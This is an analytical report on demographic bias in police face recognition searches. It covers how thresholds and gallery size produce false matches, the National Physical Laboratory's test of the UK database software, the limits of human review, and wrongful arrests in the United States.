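AI enhancement carries a similar risk, because the software can fill in missing detail with what is typical of its training images. *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (Weston, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a North Carolina sheriff stopped using AI to enhance suspect photos after withdrawing an altered picture from a public appeal. That case did not involve a face recognition search. It is not known how much the effects of editing differ between racial groups.

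### Rejecting images and declining to answer

The simplest safeguard is to refuse a search when the probe image is too poor. Bhatta and colleagues note that software can easily estimate blur and resolution, so an agency could find the quality at which its own matcher begins to fail and make that the minimum. Exposure is harder to score fairly, because a score that penalizes dark pixels would reject more photos of dark-skinned people, including well-exposed ones. Where police control the camera, as with mugshots, Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the light for each person instead.

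A quality check also leaves much of the racial gap in place. When Geradts included image quality in the calibration for one matcher, its overall error on video fell considerably, but the range of error across ancestry groups stayed the same.

A clear photo can still lead to a false match if the person is not in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a way to detect that the person is missing, using the ranks of the top match's other gallery photos. These should also be near the top if the match is correct, and lower if one photo merely happens to look similar. A classifier trained on these ranks was about equally accurate across demographic groups. The method requires several photos of each person, and it worked only with newer matchers trained with a margin-based loss, such as ArcFace.

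A more general safeguard is to let a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. Average accuracy on the cases the classifier answered rose in all five, but on CelebA, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the classifier declined more often. On a language task, declining half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 to 20 points.

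To explain this, Jones and colleagues gave each answer a margin, which equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. With a confidence threshold τ, the accuracy on answered cases is

accuracy = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average margin is 1, accuracy rises from 84% when the classifier answers every case to 96% when it declines cases below a confidence threshold of τ = 1. If the average is −0.25, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. Most answers in the second group are wrong, and many of the wrong ones are confident, so declining the uncertain cases removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that accuracy falls in this way for a broad family of symmetric curves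 whenever a group's accuracy starts below 50%.

The proposed remedy was to first use worst-group training to narrow the gaps between groups. Letting the classifier decline to answer then improved accuracy for every group at similar rates.

These tasks did not include face matching, where a shared similarity threshold already acts as a kind of refusal. As in the earlier bell-curve example, raising the threshold reduces false matches in every group but can increase the ratio between the groups' false-match rates. Fewer innocent people would then come under suspicion, but a larger share of them would belong to the group whose faces the matcher most often confuses. A police force that lets its software decline searches would therefore need to record, for each group, how many searches the software declines and how many false matches it returns in the rest.

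## How thresholds and database size turn scores into suspects

A police search compares one probe image with every face in the gallery. If the software reports only faces that score above a threshold, how often it reports the wrong person depends on that threshold and on the number of faces in the gallery.

### Why a large gallery needs a strict threshold

NIST estimates the chance of a false positive in such a search from the false match rate of a single comparison:

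FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

N is the number of faces in the gallery. The term 1 − FMR is the chance that one stranger scores below the threshold, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N strangers do. In a gallery of 100,000 faces, a false match rate of one in a million produces a false positive in about 10% of searches for people who aren't in the gallery. A rate of one in 100,000 raises that share to about 63%. At the higher rate, the software makes one false match per search on average, but some searches return several and 37% return none.

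As long as the result is small, it is close to the earlier approximation, N × FMR, so a gallery ten times as large gives about ten times as many false alarms. Britain's Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The lower figure from POST may count something different. Keeping false positives to 10% of searches in a gallery of 19 million would require a false match rate of about 1 in 180 million by the full formula.

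The number of false matches also grows with the number of searches. NIST gives the example of a casino that checks every visitor against photos of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so with 10,000 visitors a day the casino would wrongly suspect about five of them. The same calculation applies to alerts from live police cameras.

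If groups have different false match rates, each needs its own calculation. In another of NIST's examples, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches two women at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and two men at a rate of 1 in 10 million, and it never matches a woman with a man. A search for an absent woman then gives a false positive about 18% of the time, and a search for an absent man 0.8% of the time. If police ran 1,000 searches for each sex, about 96% of the false positives would be women, although women make up only a fifth of the gallery. In general,

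false positives within a group ≈ searches for its members × its gallery entries × its FMR

Only the last of these three numbers is a property of the software. The police determine the other two by choosing whom to search for and whose photos to keep.

Police also choose the threshold, but NIST says that operators often use the value their supplier recommends. If the supplier calibrated it on a different population, a group with a high false match rate will produce more false positives than expected. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, not for the average.

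### Search software that does not follow the formula

The formula holds only if the software makes N separate comparisons and each score depends only on the two faces. NIST warns that some search software works differently. Some developers adjust each score according to how the probe image scored against the rest of the gallery. A stranger whose score stands out in a gallery of a thousand may not stand out in a gallery of a million, so this adjustment can limit false positives as the gallery grows. Other developers arrange the templates in an index or a graph that links similar faces, and the search follows the links without comparing the probe to most of the gallery.

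With some of these designs, the false positive rate stays roughly constant regardless of gallery size. The error gap may change too. A one-to-one test therefore can't predict how such software will behave in a search, and NIST advises testing the search itself.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

British police search the Police National Database with FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, made by the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a Home Office-commissioned test of this version. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets: 168 white, 111 Black, 98 Asian, and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photos from London's Metropolitan Police, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of the three main ethnic groups. The equal numbers prevented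 any group from having more false positives merely because it filled more of the gallery.

The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photo was in the gallery. With no threshold, the right person ranked first in all but three. It then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photo it had left out of the gallery, so any match was false. The table shows the percentage of those searches that returned someone above each threshold. The last row shows the percentage of searches for people in the gallery that found them.

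| Person in the probe image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| White | 11.6 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian | 43.7 | 18.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Black | 51.0 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
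| Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correct matches, everyone | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 91.9 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. As in the earlier bell-curve example, a stricter threshold lowered every group's rate but increased the ratio between groups. The false positive rate for Black people was about 4 times the rate for white people at 0.7, 10 times at 0.75 and well over 100 times at 0.8.

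Campaigners and journalists have often repeated the claim that the software is 100 times worse for some groups. The gap is real, since chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand tests, but the multiple is very uncertain. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, which is what would result if a single white volunteer had caused all the false positives. One more such volunteer would have halved the ratio. The 3,914 searches also provide less information than the same number of independent searches would, because they reuse the same 401 people, and a volunteer with a lookalike in the gallery could cause repeated false positives. For Black women the standard error is 2.6 points, so their true rate at this threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

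The laboratory also found more false positives for younger people. At a threshold of 0.8, false positives occurred in 5.2% of searches for people aged 21 to 29 and in 0.1% of searches for those over 41. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, however, lists older people among the groups with higher error rates. The gallery may partly explain the laboratory's result. A quarter of its photos show people aged 22 to 31, while the quarter showing people over 40 spans an age range of more than 35 years, so older volunteers had fewer people of a similar age to match.

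False positives disappeared at a threshold of 0.9, but correct matches fell to 91.9%, from 99.0% at 0.8. The loss was uneven, with the software finding 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people, and only 83.0% of Black men. A threshold of 0.85 was a better compromise on these photos. It removed more than nine in ten of the false positives that remained at 0.8, while correct matches fell by 1.6 points, and the differences between groups became too small for the laboratory to test.

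Two effects that the laboratory did not measure could change these numbers in real searches, in opposite directions. The national database is about 100 times the size of the test gallery, so if the software follows NIST's formula, false positives would be far more common at the same threshold. A true rate of just under 0.1% could easily produce no false positives in 3,914 searches, as happened at 0.9, but it would grow to about 8% in a gallery 100 times as large. However, the volunteers' photos were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and a blurred street image would score lower against everyone, which would reduce false positives.

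### Whom a false match harms

The table groups false positives by the group of the person in the probe image, but the person harmed is the one in the gallery, who becomes a possible suspect because of an old custody photo. The two people usually belong to the same group. For one search algorithm in NIST's tests, false positives between people of different groups were generally at least ten times rarer than those between people of the same group.

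The laboratory therefore also counted how often the software returned gallery members from each group, first assuming that police searched equally often for each group and then weighting the searches by recent arrest figures for England and Wales. The next table gives the percentage of top-ranked wrong candidates from each group. Its shares of searches come from the arrest numbers that the laboratory cites.

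| Group | Candidates, equal searches, threshold 0.7 | Share of searches by arrests | Candidates by arrests, no threshold | Candidates by arrests, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Asian men | 19 | 7 | 19 | 27 |
| Black women | 37 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Black men | 12 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| White women | 8 | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| White men | 4 | 69 | 47 | 29 |

With equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of the wrong candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. Weighting the searches by arrests changed these shares to 9% for Black women and 29% for white men. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

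The conclusion is right about the totals, but the algorithm's bias still matters. With the arrest weighting and a threshold of 0.7, Black people account for about 10% of the searches and 25% of the wrong candidates, while white men account for 69% of the searches and 29% of the wrong candidates. Some of that imbalance comes from the artificial gallery, which holds as many Black women as white men. The imbalance appears even without a threshold, when white men make up 47% of the wrong candidates. The real database consists of photos taken after arrest, so it probably contains many more white men, and more of its wrong candidates would be white.

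By the same reasoning, a racial gap can arise even if the software confuses members of every group equally often. Counting only the three main ethnic groups, Black people are about 4% of the population of England and Wales and almost 10% of those arrested. If the searches and the gallery both have the same racial makeup as arrests, Black people are overrepresented by a factor of 2.3 in each. The two factors multiply, so Black people would have about five times as many false positives as they would if both matched the population. The formula gives the same result whether the arrest figures reflect offending or police choices.

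### How police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again

The government knew of the bias more than a year before it published the test on 4 December 2025. Jones (2026), in *Police: Biometrics*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, says that the Home Office received draft findings in March 2024, ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, and the final report arrived in April 2025. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said that the office, which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

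Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the findings in September 2024 and acted on them sooner than the public record suggested. They draw on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the British forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which by its own account significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council reversed the change the following month. Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell the journalists which threshold police now use.

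The fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads the police lost, because both figures include wrong matches as well as right ones. On the laboratory's photos, even a threshold of 0.9 kept more than nine in ten correct matches. If police images had been that good, the right person could have appeared in at most about 15% of searches before the change, and most of the lost matches would have been false. But pictures from shop cameras are often much worse, so forces may have lost many real leads under a strict threshold. Checking a sample of the lost matches would have shown which explanation was closer to the truth, but Wilding and Boffey mention no such check.

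Pete Fussey, who independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, said the episode raised the question of whether the technology is useful only to those who accept its biases. That would follow only if most of the matches lost to the higher threshold were correct, because losing false matches saves officers from investigating people who had nothing to do with the crime.

The reversal also changes how one should judge the police. In September 2024 they had a partial remedy for a fault in software they had not designed. By October they had chosen to drop the remedy because of its drawbacks, and from then on they knowingly accepted an unequal effect.

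Police ran more than half a million searches of the database between 2018 and 2024, but the number of people harmed is unknown. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from such searches by November 2025, but nobody had counted how many people officers questioned after a false match. By March 2026, the campaign group Liberty had told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights of alleged wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities after face recognition errors, and the committee asked the Home Secretary how many such cases there had been.

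### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office replies that the software does not make decisions, because an operator and then an investigator check its results. It says police treat a match as intelligence, meaning a lead that needs other evidence to support it. It also says that these safeguards existed before the test and that police have since reissued their training and guidance. The department has asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The laboratory tested the software without the human checks, so its results can neither confirm nor refute this defence.

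The Home Office also describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", but its figures suggest that these include ordinary police use. The department says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's table, the rate is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4% at 0.85. Unless the department meant a different measurement, the police threshold in late 2025 was probably about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups were large.

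A better argument for a low threshold is that it helps victims. A search that misses the culprit may leave a serious crime unsolved, while police can discard a wrong candidate after a closer look. The strength of this argument depends on how reliably police discard wrong candidates. A low threshold sends more wrong candidates to human reviewers, and because the software falsely matches Black and Asian people more often, more of these additional candidates are Black or Asian than the mix of searches alone would produce.

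### The age of the software and its replacement

The error gap was partly due to old software. The database gained face recognition in 2013 and an upgrade in 2021, and police still use the version that Cognitec released in 2020. Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office found in 2022 tests that the upgrade returned seven times as many correct matches as its predecessor, but also that it produced more false positives for women than for men and that results varied by race. These warning signs appeared about two years before the laboratory sent its draft findings.

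Cognitec's software has since reached version 5.9. Biometric Update quotes the company as saying that the upgrades have greatly reduced bias, and NIST's records partly support this. For West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, the false match rate of Cognitec's algorithms fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for one from 2024. But 0.5% is still far too high for a search of millions of photos, and the 2024 algorithm is not the one in version 5.9. Police in New South Wales, Australia, have also relied on old software. Until 2025, they used a Cognitec algorithm that they had licensed in 2011 and never updated.

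The Home Office has chosen another supplier, the French company Idemia, for a new national matching service. It published the laboratory's evaluation of Idemia's algorithm on its page *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025). Idemia was among the developers whose algorithms showed no detectable gaps in false positives in NIST's 2019 search trials. In December 2025 the Home Office said it would begin operational tests of the new algorithm early in 2026.

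A department spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The department's published summary makes a weaker claim, that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". The difference matters because the Cognitec software also had a setting at which the laboratory recorded no false positives for any group, but this protected nobody while police used a looser setting. In its letter of March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would have to keep to the settings without significant bias.

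The committee also inferred from the minister's replies that the new algorithm was still being piloted and that police outside the pilot were using the old one. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 inspectors found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A better algorithm would return fewer wrong candidates at any given rate of correct matches. But if police loosen the threshold until they get as many leads as before, innocent people in the database will benefit much less.

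## Whether human checks catch false matches

The Home Office gives the usual answer to reports of gaps in error rates, which is that a match is only a lead that an operator and an investigator must check. In its summary of the National Physical Laboratory's test, the department said it was confident that training and working practices "protect the public from the identified bias".

To eliminate a gap in false matches between groups, reviewers must do more than reject most wrong candidates. Suppose the software returns 100 wrong candidates from one group and 10 from another group of the same size. If reviewers reject 80% of each, 20 remain from the first group and 2 from the second. Far fewer innocent people come under suspicion, but the first group still has ten times as many. If reviewers still rejected 80% of the wrong candidates from the second group, they would have to reject 98% from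 the first to make the numbers equal.

### Reviewing a candidate list

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues recreated a check that Australian passport officers make to catch people applying under a second name. For each applicant, an earlier version of the Cognitec software that British police use searched more than a million passport photos and picked the eight photos of other people that it scored as most similar. In half the trials, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring of the eight with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the photos showed the applicant.

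In the first experiment, 36 students were right in 45.1% of trials with adult faces and 39.0% of trials with children's faces. A student who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%. A score of 45% implies many false matches. For example, a student with that score who found the applicant in half of the lists that included them would have picked a stranger from about 60% of the other lists.

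The second experiment compared 48 untrained people with two groups of passport staff. The 24 officers who checked such lists in their daily work averaged 8.2 years in the job but did no better than the untrained people. Seven facial examiners, specialists who investigate suspected fraud, scored 20 percentage points higher, but this was a very small group and they would still make many errors.

Police reviewers might do better than these participants, because the students spent only about ten seconds on each list and the two photos of each adult were nearly ten years apart. They might also do worse, because most stills from security cameras are much less clear than passport photos.

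Passport officers also make mistakes when they have only one face to check. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared ID photos with the people presenting them and accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was not related to their training or length of experience.

### Why the wrong candidates look right

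People find it easier to choose among faces that were not selected from a huge database. White, Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment by Bruce and colleagues in which people looked for a young man among ten clear photos, some taken only minutes after the picture they were comparing. Participants made errors in 30% of trials. Ageing explains part of the difference from the passport test, but so does the size of the database, because a larger one contains closer lookalikes.

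The earlier bell-curve example can show how close they get. If scores between different people have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the most similar of N strangers typically scores about s, where

N × [1 − Φ((s − μ) / σ)] = 1

If similarity scores between strangers average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the closest stranger scores about 0.31 in a gallery of 1,000, 0.48 in a gallery of a million and 0.53 in a gallery of 19 million. Only about one random pair in 19 million scores as high as 0.53, but a search of a gallery that size will usually find one.

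A search of a large gallery can be expected to find someone who looks very much like the culprit, even if the culprit is not in the gallery. A reviewer may still think that the two faces look too alike for coincidence, which would be reasonable if police had found the suspect in some other way, such as through a car registration. The reviewer can catch a false match by noticing a detail that the software missed, such as a scar or the shape of an ear, but blur and low resolution often hide these details.

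### When reviewers see the software's answer

Reviewers also know that the software has picked out the person they are looking at. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label that gave a judgment of whether the faces were the same and attributed it to a computer or another person. The labels shifted the volunteers' ratings, and the effect did not depend on the supposed source. In the British procedure, an investigator who knows that an operator has confirmed a match may therefore be swayed by the operator as well as by the software.

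Telling people to ignore the software's answer does not seem to solve the problem. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an early experiment with a fictitious algorithm that gave the right answer in 60% of trials, the wrong answer in 20% and no answer in the rest. People were more accurate when the displayed answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to disregard it. In the 2025 study, people relied more on the software when they had less time, as officers responding to a live camera alert often do.

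Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, also found that an algorithm's decision influenced people more when the faces were masked. Dark or blurred pictures might have a similar effect, since they too give the reviewer less information, but the study did not test this.

Carragher and Hancock (2023) simulated more realistic systems than one that is wrong in a fifth of trials. Theirs were more than 90% accurate, based on the performance of a real system. People were more accurate when they saw a system's decisions, but still less accurate than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and failed to correct many of its mistakes, even mistakes on pairs of faces that people usually judged correctly.

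*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) explains that a human check is useful only if the person corrects the software's errors and defers to it when the person is wrong. But reviewers do not know whether they or the software are wrong in a given case. These experiments mostly used single pairs of faces and volunteers with no special training, so they show a general tendency but cannot establish a police unit's error rate.

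### The other-race effect

People are usually worse at recognising faces from racial groups they know less well, a pattern psychologists call the other-race effect. Meissner and Brigham (2001) combined the results of 39 research articles covering nearly 5,000 participants. People were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it belonged to their own racial group, and 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it belonged to another group.

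Those figures come from memory tests, so they apply more directly to witnesses than to reviewers, who can see both pictures at once. But Megreya, White and Burton (2011) also found the effect in side-by-side comparisons, when they tested British and Egyptian participants on faces from both groups.

The effect resembles a network's poor performance on groups that were rare in its training data, but experience seems to explain only a little of it. In Meissner and Brigham's analysis, how much contact participants had with the other group accounted for about 2% of the variation.

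If most reviewers are white, the other-race effect could widen the gap that the software creates. In the example with 100 and 10 wrong candidates, suppose that reviewers reject 80% of the 10 from their own group but only 70% of the 100 from the other group. That leaves 30 and 2, so the ratio rises from 10 to 15. The size of this effect among trained police reviewers is uncertain, since most of the research tested ordinary volunteers.

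### Specialists working with algorithms

Human review can work much better than this if the reviewers are skilled and judge independently. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested several groups of people and four algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of photos. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

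The median score was 0.68 for students and 0.93 for professional facial examiners, while the best algorithm scored 0.96. When the researchers averaged that algorithm's ratings with a single examiner's, the median rose to 1.0. Averaging helped because the examiners and the algorithm tended to make different mistakes.

The examiners had not seen the algorithm's ratings, whereas a police operator sees only people the software has already selected. A police force could preserve some of the examiners' independence by hiding scores and ranks, and by having a second examiner judge the pair without knowing the first one's conclusion. The test also used only twenty pairs, too few to show how rarely such a team would make a false match, and it did not use the closest lookalikes from a database of millions.

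*Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) reports that using standard face tests to choose naturally talented reviewers for the passport task improved accuracy by only 7%. Combining the decisions of several people gave a larger gain.

### How a search contaminates a photo line-up

In a photo line-up, the suspect's picture appears among pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. If the suspect is innocent and resembles the culprit no more than the fillers do, a witness who guesses from six photos has a one-in-six chance of choosing the suspect. A witness choosing the suspect is therefore evidence of guilt, though not conclusive.

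This reasoning fails if face recognition supplied the suspect. The software searches perhaps millions of photos for the face most like the culprit's, while officers usually choose fillers who fit a general description, such as the same sex, age and build. An innocent suspect may therefore look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, and a witness with a good memory may be especially drawn to that photo. The software's match and the witness's choice both depend on the same likeness, so the choice does not independently confirm the match.

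The likelihood ratio from the discussion of forensic evidence shows how much this matters. Suppose a witness would choose the culprit's photo half the time. If the witness would choose an ordinary innocent suspect's photo 5% of the time, a positive identification has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the witness would choose an innocent lookalike's photo 25% of the time, the ratio is only 2. Suppose also that the other evidence makes a suspect found by the search 50% likely to be guilty. The identification should raise that probability to 67%, but a detective who overlooks the effect of the search would raise it to 91%.

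Choosing lineup fillers who look more like the culprit would reduce the problem, but evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face is better. A phone record or work rota can show that the suspect was somewhere else, however closely they resemble the culprit.

### What British inspectors found

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its report on retrospective searches by police forces and the National Crime Agency on 11 November 2026. The inspection recorded 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software.

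Reviewers therefore had candidates to check in about 216,000 searches. If they wrongly accepted someone in 1% of these, they would produce more than 2,000 false leads a year. The 74% is higher than the 56% that police chiefs recorded before they briefly raised the threshold in 2024. This suggests that people still do most of the filtering, although the two figures may have been calculated differently.

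Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to inspectors quoted in Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian article (RFR is retrospective facial recognition). Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action". These findings show that human checks sometimes fail in practice, but they do not give a failure rate.

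The inspectors also reported problems at earlier steps: users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted. People in those photos can still be falsely matched. When investigators skip further enquiries, people from ethnic minorities face a higher risk because the algorithm still wrongly flags them more often.

The inspectors found that some investigators mistook a lead for evidence. Pete Fussey pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, but the report gave examples of investigators who accepted the suggested match without further checks. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said that the police remained committed to using it in an ethical, proportionate and responsible way, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities",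 but this statement does not address the finding.

Better records would show how often this happens. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that police were not logging their use of these searches, so people could become suspects without knowing why. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (2026) reports that the data protection regulator's audits found worse compliance for retrospective searches than for live cameras, and that the regulator asked for clearer records and better training. To test whether human review protects the public from the software's bias, forces would need to record every candidate that reviewers accepted, that person's ethnic group, and whether later enquiries cleared them.

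## Arrests of the wrong person after a false match

British inspectors found investigators who treated a match as proof, but American lawsuits show in more detail how a match leads to an arrest. Most of that detail comes from the plaintiffs, so any point the police have not conceded remains an allegation.

### Robert Dillon, Florida

The fullest account is in *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), from the Florida affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU, a campaign group, represents several people arrested after false matches. The plaintiff, Robert Dillon, is a white crab fisherman from Fort Myers.

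In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home, asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning an officer used a phone to photograph the security footage as it played on a computer screen. The man's face was in partial shadow and turned away from the camera, and photographing a screen loses further detail. Dillon's lawyers believe police searched with these photos, although officers had access to the original video.

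Scott O'Connell, the officer in charge of the case, sent the pictures to other police forces. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a face recognition program and, according to O'Connell's notes, reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The figure was a similarity score, not a probability. Dillon alleges that the sergeant did not pass on the other candidates or their scores. If the next candidate had scored 92%, the match would have been weak evidence that Dillon was the person in the pictures.

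O'Connell called Dillon that afternoon. By Dillon's account, O'Connell compared Dillon's mugshot with the video and said he was convinced. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024 another officer showed six photos to the restaurant's manager, who had worked on the night of the incident but had been busy and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure.

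The same manager had told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer. If she was right, she had probably picked the wrong photo, because Dillon lived 300 miles away. A search of licence plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This supported his denial only weakly, since such cameras miss some cars and a suspect can travel in someone else's. Police never showed the girl any photos. Dillon's lawyers believe that the man ordered through an app and that police never asked McDonald's for the records.

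O'Connell applied for a warrant in July 2024, after six months without further investigation. He cited the 93% match and the manager's choice but left out Dillon's denial, his distance from the restaurant, the plate search and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. Dillon spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that by then he had sent them text messages showing that he had worked as usual on the day of the crime.

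The police department already had a written policy that face recognition results were "strictly investigative leads". It required officers to make their own "identity determination" before acting but did not define that term, so an officer could reasonably have thought a photo line-up was enough.

It isn't clear which software made the match. The first complaint attributed the match to a statewide system run by the Pinellas County sheriff, which Biometric Update says uses algorithms from Idemia. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July, drops the Pinellas sheriff from the case and no longer names the system. Dillon's arrest therefore can't be compared with test results for any particular algorithm.

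### Robert Williams, Porcha Woodruff and Trevis Williams

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 over the theft of watches from a shop. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in his case, the probe image from the shop's security camera was grainy and badly lit, and the thief was not looking at the camera. A face recognition search returned Williams as a possible match, and police put his photo in a line-up. The witness who chose it was a security contractor who had watched the footage but had not seen the theft, so she was comparing the same two faces as the software. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

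Three years later the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman, for a carjacking. A search using an image from security video had returned an old booking photo of her, and the victim had then picked that photo from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. Officers held her for about 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the charges the following month.

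New York police were looking for a man who had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan. A search with a security camera image returned a photo of Trevis Williams, who is Black, and the woman picked him from a photo line-up. Police arrested him in April 2025. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU point out that he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. His phone records also showed that he was miles away in Brooklyn at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

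A face template contains no information about height, weight or pregnancy, so an officer could have used these to check the software's result. Yu and Wessler give another example from Detroit, where police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 although he had tattoos covering his arms and the suspect did not. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

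### People arrested far from the crime

Randal Quran Reid was driving to his mother's house in Georgia in November 2022 when police stopped him on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A thief there had used a stolen credit card to buy two purses for more than $8,000. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a detective in Jefferson Parish ran an image from the shop's cameras through Clearview AI's face recognition software, which matched it to Reid. In his warrant application, the detective attributed the identification to "a credible source" and did not mention face recognition. A detective in Baton Rouge then used that identification to get a second warrant for a similar theft.

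Reid spent six days in jail. His family hired a Louisiana lawyer, who showed the sheriff's office that the man in the video was much heavier and lacked a mole that Reid has (Thanawala, 2023, *AI facial recognition tech leads to wave of lawsuits from Black plaintiffs*). The sheriff's office had also obtained warrants against two other people for the same theft, citing "a credible source" each time, and later withdrew those warrants.

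US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had used face recognition to link her to a bank fraud. She had never been to North Dakota, and her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crime, according to Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026). She spent six months in jail. Fargo's then police chief later admitted errors in the investigation and apologised to the community, but not to her.

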